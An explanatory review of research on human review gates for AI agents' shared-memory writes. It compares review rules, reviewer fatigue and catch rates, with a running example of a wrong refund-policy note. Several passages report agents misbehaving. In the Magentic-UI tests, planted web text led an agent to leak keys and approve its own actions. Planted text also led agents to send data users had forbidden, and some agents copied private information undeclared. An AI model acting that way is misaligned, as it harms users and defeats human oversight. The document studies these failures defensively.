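MemTX only records the last two, so somebody still has to cancel the reminder and write to the customer. MemTX also treats each tool as permanently reversible or irreversible, so it can't represent a refund that the company can cancel only until the payment settles.

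Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five models on 90 cases they wrote themselves, using mock tools. On a measure of whether the right records were retracted, MemTX scored 1.0 with four of the models and 0.96 with the fifth. Methods with no repair step scored 0.833, or five sixths, with every model. The cases fall into six groups of equal size, one of which concerns retraction, so these methods probably failed that group completely and handled the other five.

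Good rollback did not prevent harm by itself. In a separate test with 24 refund episodes, MemTX took no irreversible actions based on a wrong value. A rival system to which the researchers had added cascading retraction matched its rollback scores almost exactly, yet took such actions in 17–25% of episodes. MemTX also checks beliefs before committing them and blocks irreversible actions while entries are pending, which the rival did only in part.

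MemTX added modest overhead. It made about 1.5 checks for conflicting entries per case and, with three of the models, used up to 14% more tokens than the other methods.

Its main weakness is that it can repair only recorded links. In one group of harder cases, where an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it, every method failed every case with every model. With GPT-5.5, the agent copied the text without declaring its source, so the system had no link to follow. CPB found the same gap. It instructed agents to declare any shared entry that a claim relied on, but Qwen's agents declared none across 78 candidates.

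A log of reads is more dependable, because software can record which runs retrieved the note without relying on the model to report them. But the log can't show which runs used it. If the 60-day note was retrieved in 40 conversations, a colleague has to check all 40, even if only six customers got a wrong promise.

At $2 per conversation, that adds $80 to the loss, enough to reverse two of the earlier results. With 15% adoption, L rises from $30 to $110, and the gate saves more than it costs. With 98% adoption, L rises from $196 to $276, and the gate saves more than it costs even if the reviewer catches only 20% of errors. Both margins are small, so a company with slightly different costs could get the opposite result.

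Agents can also keep believing a claim after its original support has gone. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, simulated 30 agents that could each see how many of their neighbors believed a claim about the next day's weather. The researchers added more and more agents that never gave up the claim, until everyone believed it, and then removed that pressure. The other agents kept believing the claim, each supported by its neighbors.

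The models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and nobody in the simulation presented evidence against the claim. A correction that quotes the contract might work much better. But the result suggests that deleting the 60-day note isn't enough if agents have already repeated it to each other in messages or in their own notes.

### When versioning or a short expiry is enough

Keeping old versions of each entry can replace an approval gate when work based on a wrong entry is easy to redo. Suppose the agent sorts support tickets using a shared list that matches product names to teams, and a wrong entry sends 40 tickets to the wrong team's queue overnight. If nobody has opened them by morning, the company can restore the old list and rerun the sorting for 10 cents a ticket, or $4 in total, far below $99. The company needs to know which version each run used, and in LangGraph the developer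 has to keep that history separately.

Versioning also works when the harmful step comes later. If the company pays refunds only on Fridays and someone checks the notes against the contract on Thursdays, a wrong note from Monday can still lead to wrong promises in emails, but it won't lead to a wrong payment.

An expiry time limits how many times a note is read. At five reads an hour and $4.90 per read, the cost of a wrong note reaches the $99 threshold after about four hours. If each read also adds $2 of clean-up, the cost reaches the threshold in just under three hours. A note such as "The payment service is down this morning" could expire after two hours, too soon to justify a review.

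The refund window is a poor candidate for expiry, because the agent needs it again as soon as the note lapses. With a four-hour expiry and a 160-hour working month, the agent would read the contract and write the note 40 times. If each reading has a 5% chance of error, about two of those notes will be wrong, and each can cost $98 before it expires, so the expected loss is $196 a month. A single note with no expiry has a 5% chance of costing $196, an expected loss of $9.80. If the model misreads the contract every time because of its wording, expiry doesn't help, because each new note repeats the error.

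MemTX gives every record a validity period and checks that period before committing. Removing the check didn't change any of the results in its scripted tests, so those tests don't show how much expiry helps.

A company can also make agents less likely to adopt a wrong note. Storing the text of clause 4 next to the note gives the agent true information to weigh against it, as in CPB. Becker and colleagues found that one sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the group voted, and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. When the information was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting. Adding it takes little enough effort to use it alongside a gate.

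Another option is to require approval for each refund rather than for the note. That protects against more kinds of error, including ones unrelated to the note. But reviewing 40 refunds at $2 each costs $80, while reviewing the note once costs $2.

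## Choosing which proposals a person must review

At $2 per review, a team whose agents propose 500 notes a day would spend $1,000 a day reviewing them all. Saving them all without review would cost more, about $4,900 a day if 5% are wrong and each wrong one costs $196. But if the reviewer's catch rate falls from the 50% assumed earlier to 25%, the reviews and the sound notes she wrongly rejects cost slightly more than the wrong notes she catches would have. A large number of requests may itself lower her catch rate this much.

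### When more review lets more errors through

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. The test set had 125 actions a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or deploying code, and 83 of them were risky enough to need approval or a block. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

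| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything did worse because the simulated reviewer used up attention on harmless actions and had less left for dangerous ones. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one can rest during breaks and after work.

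There is some evidence that real reviewers change in this direction. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and they wrote fewer comments, although the researchers can't rule out that the code got better.

Some users who are asked to review every proposal turn the prompts off and stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and 80 involved automatic approval. Some of these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

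### Sorting actions by what they could do

The simplest rule selects proposals by type of operation. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory operations, sends additions, deletions and merges to a person, who sees the proposed change next to the current entry. Reading a memory or letting it expire needs no approval by default. This keeps harmless operations out of the queue, but a team with 500 new notes a day would still have to review all 500.

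Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, has agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. It makes finer distinctions between actions, using a two-stage "action guard" (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). In the first stage, the software looks up the label that the developer gave to that type of action.

| Developer's label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
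| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve or refuse |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action runs at once |

The second stage applies only to the "maybe" cases. The model receives the proposed action and the history of the run. Its instructions list things to consider, including whether the action is hard to undo, affects privacy or data, or could affect other people. It must answer "yes" or "no", and "yes" if unsure. Clicking a button that sends an email or makes a purchase needs approval, but typing a harmless search query doesn't. The instructions are less clear about creating files, which appears among the examples of actions that need approval and of actions that don't.

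Reversibility is a poor guide to which shared notes a person should review. The refund note is easy to overwrite, so a developer might reasonably label the write "never irreversible", and the note would be saved without review. With the label "maybe", the model should ask for approval because the note affects other people. But a correct 30-day note affects them too, so it would also need approval. The guard sorts actions by how much harm they could do, which is little help in finding the 25 wrong notes among 500.

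#### Whether anyone tested the guard

Mozannar and colleagues did not measure how often the guard let a risky action through or stopped a harmless one. For the automated benchmarks, they switched it off, so the system approved every action.

Twelve people used the full system for an hour each. Two thought it asked for approval about as often as it should, and two preferred more requests than necessary. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third option besides approving and refusing. These are opinions about convenience, and the study did not test whether participants caught errors.

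The researchers also ran 24 adversarial scenarios, in which users made risky requests or websites were designed to trick the agent. None of the attacks succeeded with the default settings. But the system also ran its agents in isolated containers and gave them a browser without the user's passwords, so the result reflects all the protections together. In one scenario, the agent printed the system's environment variables, which often contain secret keys, but exposed none because the container had no keys in it.

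With the protections switched off, text planted on web pages got the agent to leak private keys. It also got the agent to log into its own control page and approve its own actions.

### Risk tiers in vendor guidance

Amazon Web Services recommends a similar division to its customers. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* puts each agent action into one of three tiers.

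| Tier | Which actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent proceeds |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent proceeds and an operator is aware of it |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | A person must approve first |

An automatic filter removes proposals that break a policy before a person sees them, and the company monitors the queue's length. The filter would not stop the 60-day note, because no policy forbids a note about refunds.

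A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lets only read operations proceed without approval and requires one reviewer even for low-risk writes. Under that rule, the refund note would have to wait for a person, whereas under the three tiers it could be saved without approval, with or without a notification. A team that adopts risk tiers therefore still has to decide which tier writes to shared memory belong in.

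AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision about risk if the model reads the same untrusted text as the agent, since an attacker could plant text that makes a dangerous request look harmless. It recommends deciding by fixed rules, which can use a model's opinion as one input. Magentic-UI's design conflicts with this advice because its model reads the history of the run, which may contain such text. However, the model can only decide on actions that the developer has labeled "maybe".

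For routine operations, AWS allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later operations that match it proceed without another review. Each approval should cover a specific command or resource, and a reviewer should be able to revoke it.

The guidance reports no results, so it shows what one vendor recommends but not whether tiers work. A low-risk label can also be wrong, as it often was for the translation shortcut in *Guarded Commits*.

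### Sorting candidates by their evidence

A selection rule has to look at the support for each note to find the ones most likely to be wrong. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) propose GovMem, a system that does this for memories drawn from the work of several agents. The full design can send a doubtful claim to a person, but the version in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark had no human reviewers.

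Suppose five support agents each report that the refund window is 60 days. GovMem handles their reports in four steps:

1. It merges the reports into one candidate and keeps a record of where each came from.
2. It groups reports that depend on one another because they share a source, a prompt, a tool or an earlier step. If all five agents read the same outdated help page, their reports count as one piece of support.
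3. It searches for counterevidence, such as billing code that uses 30 days, and assigns a scope. The 60 days might be right for premium customers only, or for last year's contract.
4. It promotes the candidate to shared memory, rejects it, or marks it "needs-review" for a person.

GovMem runs separately from the agents doing the work. It needs access to their original records because a summary may not show that five reports came from one source. Its search for counterevidence might expose a single agent's misreading of the contract if it turned up clause 4 or the billing code, but grouping reports would not.

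#### The comparison on 120 candidates

Qi and colleagues compared GovMem with other rules on 120 candidate memories from their own project. Human annotators considered 67 of them safe to write automatically. The other 53, called unsafe here, include some that might be useful after a person has checked them.

One alternative checked only sources and scope. Another gave GPT-5.5 information about each candidate's evidence and let it decide. The simplest sent every candidate with dependent sources to a person and applied the check on sources and scope to the rest. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

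| Rule | Written automatically | Unsafe among those written (false promotion) | Sent to a person (review load) | Share of the 67 safe candidates written automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write everything | 120 | 53 (44.2%) | 0 | 100% |
| Check sources and scope | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 5 (4.2%) | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 decides | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 45 (37.5%) | 97.0% |
| Review all correlated claims | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 (49.2%) | 88.1% |
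| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 83 (69.2%) | 44.8% |

GovMem reduced false promotion from 37.1% to 3.2%, mostly by sending candidates to people for review. It wrote fewer than half of the safe candidates without human review. A simpler rule, reviewing all correlated claims, let through one more unsafe candidate but needed 24 fewer reviews. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't beat this rule. They argue that GovMem's records of sources, scope and counterevidence could help a company automate more decisions later.

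The 3.2% rate comes from one unsafe candidate out of 31, so it is imprecise. That candidate was among the 35 the researchers set aside for testing. GovMem promoted only nine of those 35, so its false promotion rate on the test candidates was 11.1%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 37.5%.

GovMem did much better in an earlier test on artificial data. It reduced false promotion from 59.7% to 4.0%, wrote 96% of the good candidates and sent only 15.1% to a person. But that data contained the kinds of copied and outdated claims that GovMem looks for.

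#### What reviewers' own errors do to the comparison

The false promotion metric counts only the unsafe candidates that a rule writes automatically. An unsafe candidate sent to a person counts as a success, even if the reviewer then approves it. GovMem sent 46 unsafe candidates to review, GPT-5.5 sent 43, and the rule for correlated claims sent 51.

If reviewers catch half of these, the rules' results are much closer. GovMem lets 24 unsafe candidates into the store in total, the rule for correlated claims about 28, and GPT-5.5 about 29. The check on sources and scope is still clearly worse, at about 42.

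Reviewers with fewer requests might catch more of the unsafe candidates, which could close the remaining gap. If they caught 60% under GPT-5.5, with its 45 requests, and 50% under GovMem, with its 83, both would end at about 24. Nobody has measured whether the catch rate would change this much. But a company that chooses a rule by its false promotion rate alone could pay for almost twice as many reviews and get no fewer errors.

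### How many hours the reviews take

A team with 500 candidates a day can convert the review loads above into hours by assuming a time per review. If the reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, the earlier price of $2 pays for three minutes, which is probably enough to compare one line with one contract clause. A claim about several systems might take ten minutes.

| Rule | Reviews a day | Hours a day at 3 minutes each | Hours a day at 10 minutes each |
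|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 500 | 25 | 83 |
| GovMem | 346 | 17.3 | 58 |
| Review all correlated claims | 246 | 12.3 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 decides | 188 | 9.4 | 31 |
| Check sources and scope | 21 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

If one person can review carefully for six hours a day, GovMem needs three full-time reviewers when each review takes three minutes and ten when each takes ten minutes. The rule for correlated claims needs about two reviewers at three minutes and seven at ten. With three people sharing GovMem's queue, each would still handle about 115 requests a day, more than twice the highest capacity in Turan's simulation.

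These review loads could be quite different elsewhere. About 44% of the candidates in the comparison were unsafe, while the refund example assumes that 5% of proposals are wrong. A team whose agents mostly work from separate, reliable documents would send fewer candidates to people under any evidence-based rule.

### Candidates from outside the project

Qi and colleagues also tried GovMem on public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They picked 133 especially informative candidates from a pool of 361. Two people labeled each one independently, then resolved their disagreements.

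| Why the researchers picked the candidates | Number | Safe to write automatically | Needs review | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They had passed a check for verified evidence | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| GovMem had promoted them, but they looked suspicious | 72 | 0 | 17 | 55 |
| They were borderline | 50 | 0 | 2 | 48 |
| Total | 133 | 0 | 19 | 114 |

None of the candidates was safe to write automatically. The 11 in the top row had seemed the best, but their "verified evidence" was mostly standard output from a testing tool, warnings or lists of files, none of which supported the claim. Other candidates described what an agent had tried on one task, including failed edits, as if it were lasting knowledge about the project.

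GovMem's low false promotion rate on the project's own data did not carry over to these records, where it promoted at least 72 candidates that people later refused to write. The researchers deliberately chose many suspicious cases, so the result doesn't mean that agents never produce a memory worth saving.

#### What the reviewers disagreed about

Before resolving their differences, the two reviewers gave the same label to 78 of the 133 candidates, or 58.6%. If they had labeled at random, each using every label as often as they actually did, they would have agreed on about 48%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.208.

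Most of the disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious candidate or send it for further review. The reviewers never both called the same candidate safe. They were therefore closer on whether a candidate should go straight into memory than the 58.6% suggests. But the set contained hardly any candidates worth saving, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers would agree on a good one.

The choice between "reject" and "needs-review" affects how many candidates people must review. If one reviewer would reject a candidate and another would ask for more checking, even a perfect rule would have no fixed number of candidates to send to people. Such disagreement also affects any measured catch rate, because a reviewer who departs from the official label may be applying a different standard.

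The reviewers also agreed on only 56.4% of the labels for how a candidate's sources depended on one another (kappa 0.397). This weakens the case for the simpler rule, "review all correlated claims", because a person or program must first decide which claims are correlated.

Reviewers should disagree less about a refund window, because both can read clause 4. For claims that no document settles, a company could write down what evidence a note needs and occasionally have two people label the same sample. If they often disagreed, whether a note enters the store would depend partly on who reviews it.

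### Whether models know when to ask

A company could let the agent decide when it needs a person, instead of applying a separate rule. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested this kind of judgment by giving models a piece of information from an earlier conversation and a later situation where it might matter. The models then had to choose one of four actions.

| Action | Example | Why |
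|---|---|---|
| Persist | "I always prefer dark mode" | The user stated a lasting preference |
| Ephemeral | "Use APA for this report" | It applies to one report only |
| Verify | A restaurant is open tonight, and the user wants to rely on that next month | An outside source can settle it |
| Clarify | "Make it like last time", when several earlier files fit | Only the user knows |

Only "clarify" takes up a person's time. The refund note calls for "verify" because the contract settles the question. If agents could tell which one a note needs, they could check many notes against documents themselves and leave people the questions that only people can answer.

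The test had 70 questions. In the columns marked "with rules", the prompt included five rules for choosing. In the last column, the model chose a tool, such as one that writes to memory or one that asks the user, instead of naming an action.

| Model | Correct, definitions only | Correct, with rules | Chose "verify" when needed, with rules | Chose "clarify" when needed, with rules | Correct when choosing a tool |
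|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 86% | 94% | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 84% | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 63% | 94% | 8% | 34% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 63% | 73% | 89% | 25% | 16% |

Across three kinds of prompt, all four models recognized the need to check a source more often than the need to ask the user. The test is too small to establish this as a general weakness, since only 12 questions called for "clarify". After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant in three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, none of them with a Claude model. The questions were also predictable enough that always giving the most common answer for each category would have scored 80%.

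The drop in the last column is more worrying for an approval gate, because agents act through tools. Gemma called the memory-writing tool 41 times in 70 questions, 34 of them wrongly, and never asked the user. Each model's choice of tool matched its own earlier label in at most 57% of cases. The tool prompts had different wording and left out the five rules, so the tools themselves may not have caused the drop. But a team should test an agent with the tools and prompt it will use, since an agent that scores well at naming the right action may not choose the right tool.

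People also found real conversations harder to label. Two annotators agreed on 94% of the 70 questions the researchers wrote, while two others agreed on 74% of the items from real conversations, even after excluding any that either of them considered unusable.

#### Deciding when the note is used

The models in this test knew how the information would be used, but a reviewer at a write gate usually doesn't. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored 60 days ago. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents there, checking the address is more trouble than an occasional mistake. If it is about to send something valuable, it should check the same address first.

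For example, a company could let the agent use the refund note without further checks to answer general questions, but make it reread the contract before promising a $4,000 refund. This makes it less important to get every decision right when a note is written. It won't help with the many small errors that a frequently used note can cause, because no single error would justify a check.

### Checking the proposals that nobody reviewed

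Any selection rule can miss proposals that a person should have seen, and those proposals never appear in the review queue. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) encounters this problem in a study of agents that can ask the user only a limited number of questions. When an agent could look up what the user had already said, reviewing its own questions before sending them reduced the demand on the user's attention by 12.7%, with little loss in performance. Without that memory, the agent dropped valuable questions as well as worthless ones. But the score for question quality covered only the questions that the agent asked, so it could not show which others the agent should have asked.

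For shared notes, a team can check a random sample of those written without review to estimate how many are unsafe. Under the rule of reviewing all correlated claims, a team with 500 candidates a day would write about 254 without review, and about 8 of them would be unsafe at the rate in Qi and colleagues' comparison. Checking 20 of the 254 takes an hour a day at three minutes each. Over 20 working days, the team would check 400 notes and would expect to find about 13 unsafe ones if the reviewers caught every error. If they found 40, the rule would be letting through at least three times as many unsafe notes as the comparison suggested, and the team could send more candidates to review.

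## Experiments on whether reviewers catch agents' errors

Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing which proposals were wrong. An approval log doesn't show this, because a missed error looks the same in the log as a correct proposal. Researchers therefore plant errors or use tasks with known answers. In recent experiments of this kind, people caught between about a quarter and three quarters of the errors, depending on the task and on what they could see. None of the experiments tested a reviewer who decides whether an agent may write to a shared store.

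### Hidden defects in code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in a function, they had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

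The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In each round of three tasks, one function was correct, one visibly failed the checks, and one had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. In one task, the function had to total each member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

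One participant did no work on the last silent defect, which leaves 71 cases. Participants resolved 28 of them, or 39%.

| How far participants got | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
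| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it, including two cases found another way | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) | 28 (39.4%) |

Participants left 43 defects unresolved, and most of these failures happened early. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, and in six more they relied on the required checks alone. These 29 cases make up two thirds of the total. In five others, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. In the last four, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

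A reviewer of the 60-day note could fail in the same ways, for example by relying on generic checks such as confirming that the note is clearly worded or asking the agent whether it is sure.

The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Results also varied with skill. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

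### Why participants did better in the second round

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Anyone who had missed the silent defect now knew that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant said the results made them think there might be a trap in the questions, and they checked more thoroughly afterwards. Participants had also gained practice from the first three tasks.

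Easier tasks probably don't explain the gain, because the researchers varied which set of tasks came first, and the gain remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the task (p = 0.009).

Participants' checks were more effective in the second round, though no more frequent. They examined a relevant risk in 63% of cases, up from 50%. They also understood the evidence they produced better, recognizing the defect in 19 of the 20 cases where the evidence revealed it, up from 11 of 15. Of the changes at each stage, only the increases in defects recognized and defects resolved were statistically significant.

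Practice alone could explain the whole gain, because every participant saw the results and no group practiced without feedback. There is weak evidence that practice isn't the full explanation. Participants resolved about 40% of the silent defects that followed the visible failure and 39% of those that came before it, even though the former came later in the round on average. If each task had made people noticeably better, the gap should have been larger. But the tasks varied too much in difficulty for this comparison to settle the question.

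Suspicion may also have played a part. People who learn that an experiment contains traps will look for them, but that suspicion wouldn't carry over to a job where 95% of proposals are sound. To separate these explanations, researchers would need one group that repeats the tasks without seeing results and another that is told only that some defects pass the checks.

Older trials of scientific peer review suggest that general training has limited effects. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 522 reviewers in one trial found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors in their first review, and short training packages improved this only modestly. Reviewers may learn more from seeing their own mistakes than from general training, but neither study compared the two.

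Any extra caution may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true effect could be much smaller. If the effect is real, it matters for a gate on shared notes, because nearly every error there would follow a run of correct proposals.

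### Reviewing the record of a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on how well people find errors in a trace, the record of plans, actions and screenshots that an agent shows its user. Each study had 12 participants and used Microsoft's Magentic-UI. All the participants worked for a large technology company and knew something about agents.

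In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace. They had the agent add a pizza to a restaurant cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the appetizer list and ten of twelve at the aquarium calculation.

These figures measure the combined work of person and agent, so they aren't catch rates. The aquarium task comes close to giving one. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, though the cart held two.

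The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" version explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

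When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows the sequence of steps but little about how well the agent carried them out. For the refund note, the flowchart would show "open contract, find refund clause, write note", the same steps a careful person would take, but not that the agent misread the clause.

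For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
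| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch more errors. The small rise in accuracy came from two correct answers that they no longer rejected. They found errors about 15% faster, although with so few participants the confidence interval for this difference includes zero.

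The interface's design may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account of its work, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. A reviewer of the refund note might see a check mark beside "Matches the contract" that was based on the same misreading as the note.

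### Why speed and confidence don't replace accuracy

A faster review costs less, but if the catch rate stays the same, just as many wrong notes get through. Across all judgments, the new interface saved about 12 seconds per review, worth 13 cents at the $40 an hour assumed earlier.

A reviewer can also be fast because she skips an important check. In the Python study, participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they left the silent defect in place and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, but rewarding short review times in that study would still have mostly rewarded people for missing defects.

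If reviewers were less confident when they were wrong, a company could send the approvals they were less sure of to a second person. This might have worked with the ordinary trace, where participants' confidence averaged 3.64 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.05 when they accepted a right one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71, so confidence no longer distinguished correct approvals from mistaken ones.

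Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After they saw their first-round results, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

Asking people how thoroughly they checked worked somewhat better. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a company couldn't use them to rank reviewers.

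### Approving or denying an action before it runs

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles an approval checkpoint. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions that an agent proposed, half of which violated the user's instructions.

In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can spot the violation only if she knows how the agent made the file.

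Each participant used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Violations caught | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

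Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Reorganizing the same facts may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points in favor of the reorganized one, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rearranged information that was largely available in the ordinary trace, reviewers' catch rate didn't change. The evidence is therefore stronger for showing reviewers the source than for any particular layout.

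A one-line refund note with an approve button resembles the weakest of these screens. Adding clause 4 and the steps that led to the note would make it more like the third screen. With the fuller screens, participants also rejected more legitimate requests. If these rates carried over to the refund example, then at its prices the best screen would justify its extra time and rejections over the weakest if a wrong note costs about $48 or more.

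The statements about consequences were always correct in this study, so it didn't test what reviewers do when one is wrong. Hossain and colleagues designed the statements to come from a monitor that records the agent's actions and never relies on the agent's own description of them. The reorganized screen also didn't help participants catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. They missed 7 of 30 with it and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

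*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives some support for showing reviewers sources, though its participants checked court filings rather than an agent's work. An AI assistant with citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points when they checked the filings against legal requirements. On major errors, they improved both at rejecting invalid cases and at accepting valid ones.

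#### Fewer prompts and standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

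| Method | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In this experiment, the group with 18 prompts blocked the largest share, so there was no sign that people review more carefully when they get fewer requests. But the session took about 11 minutes, probably too short for fatigue to matter much.

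Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, while people who were asked about every action approved 40%. The reason isn't clear. People who strongly objected to an action may have blocked it with a "never" rule, leaving mostly willing people to answer the prompts. This could explain only part of the difference, because the group blocked fewer actions even with its automatic blocks included. Yan also assigned some participants to this group without randomization.

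Not every approval here was a mistake. Among people who approved each action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted the call. A refund note is different because whether it is correct depends on the contract, not on what the reviewer wants.

#### Comparisons with and without oversight

Hossain and colleagues compared runs with and without an automatic gate that could block agents' actions. Without the gate, two agents carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. With it, the counts fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120. This shows that a check before the action can prevent a lot of harm when it finds the violation, but the experiment did not measure how often a human reviewer would find it.

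In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent that used websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Ending the task is safe, but an approval checkpoint that worked this way would also block many valid writes. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as a result.

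### Editing instead of approving or rejecting

No published experiment appears to compare reviewers who can only approve or reject with reviewers who can also edit. Existing studies offer indirect evidence that rejecting and editing are different tasks. A reviewer can reject a proposal knowing only that it is wrong, but to edit it she also has to know how to correct it.

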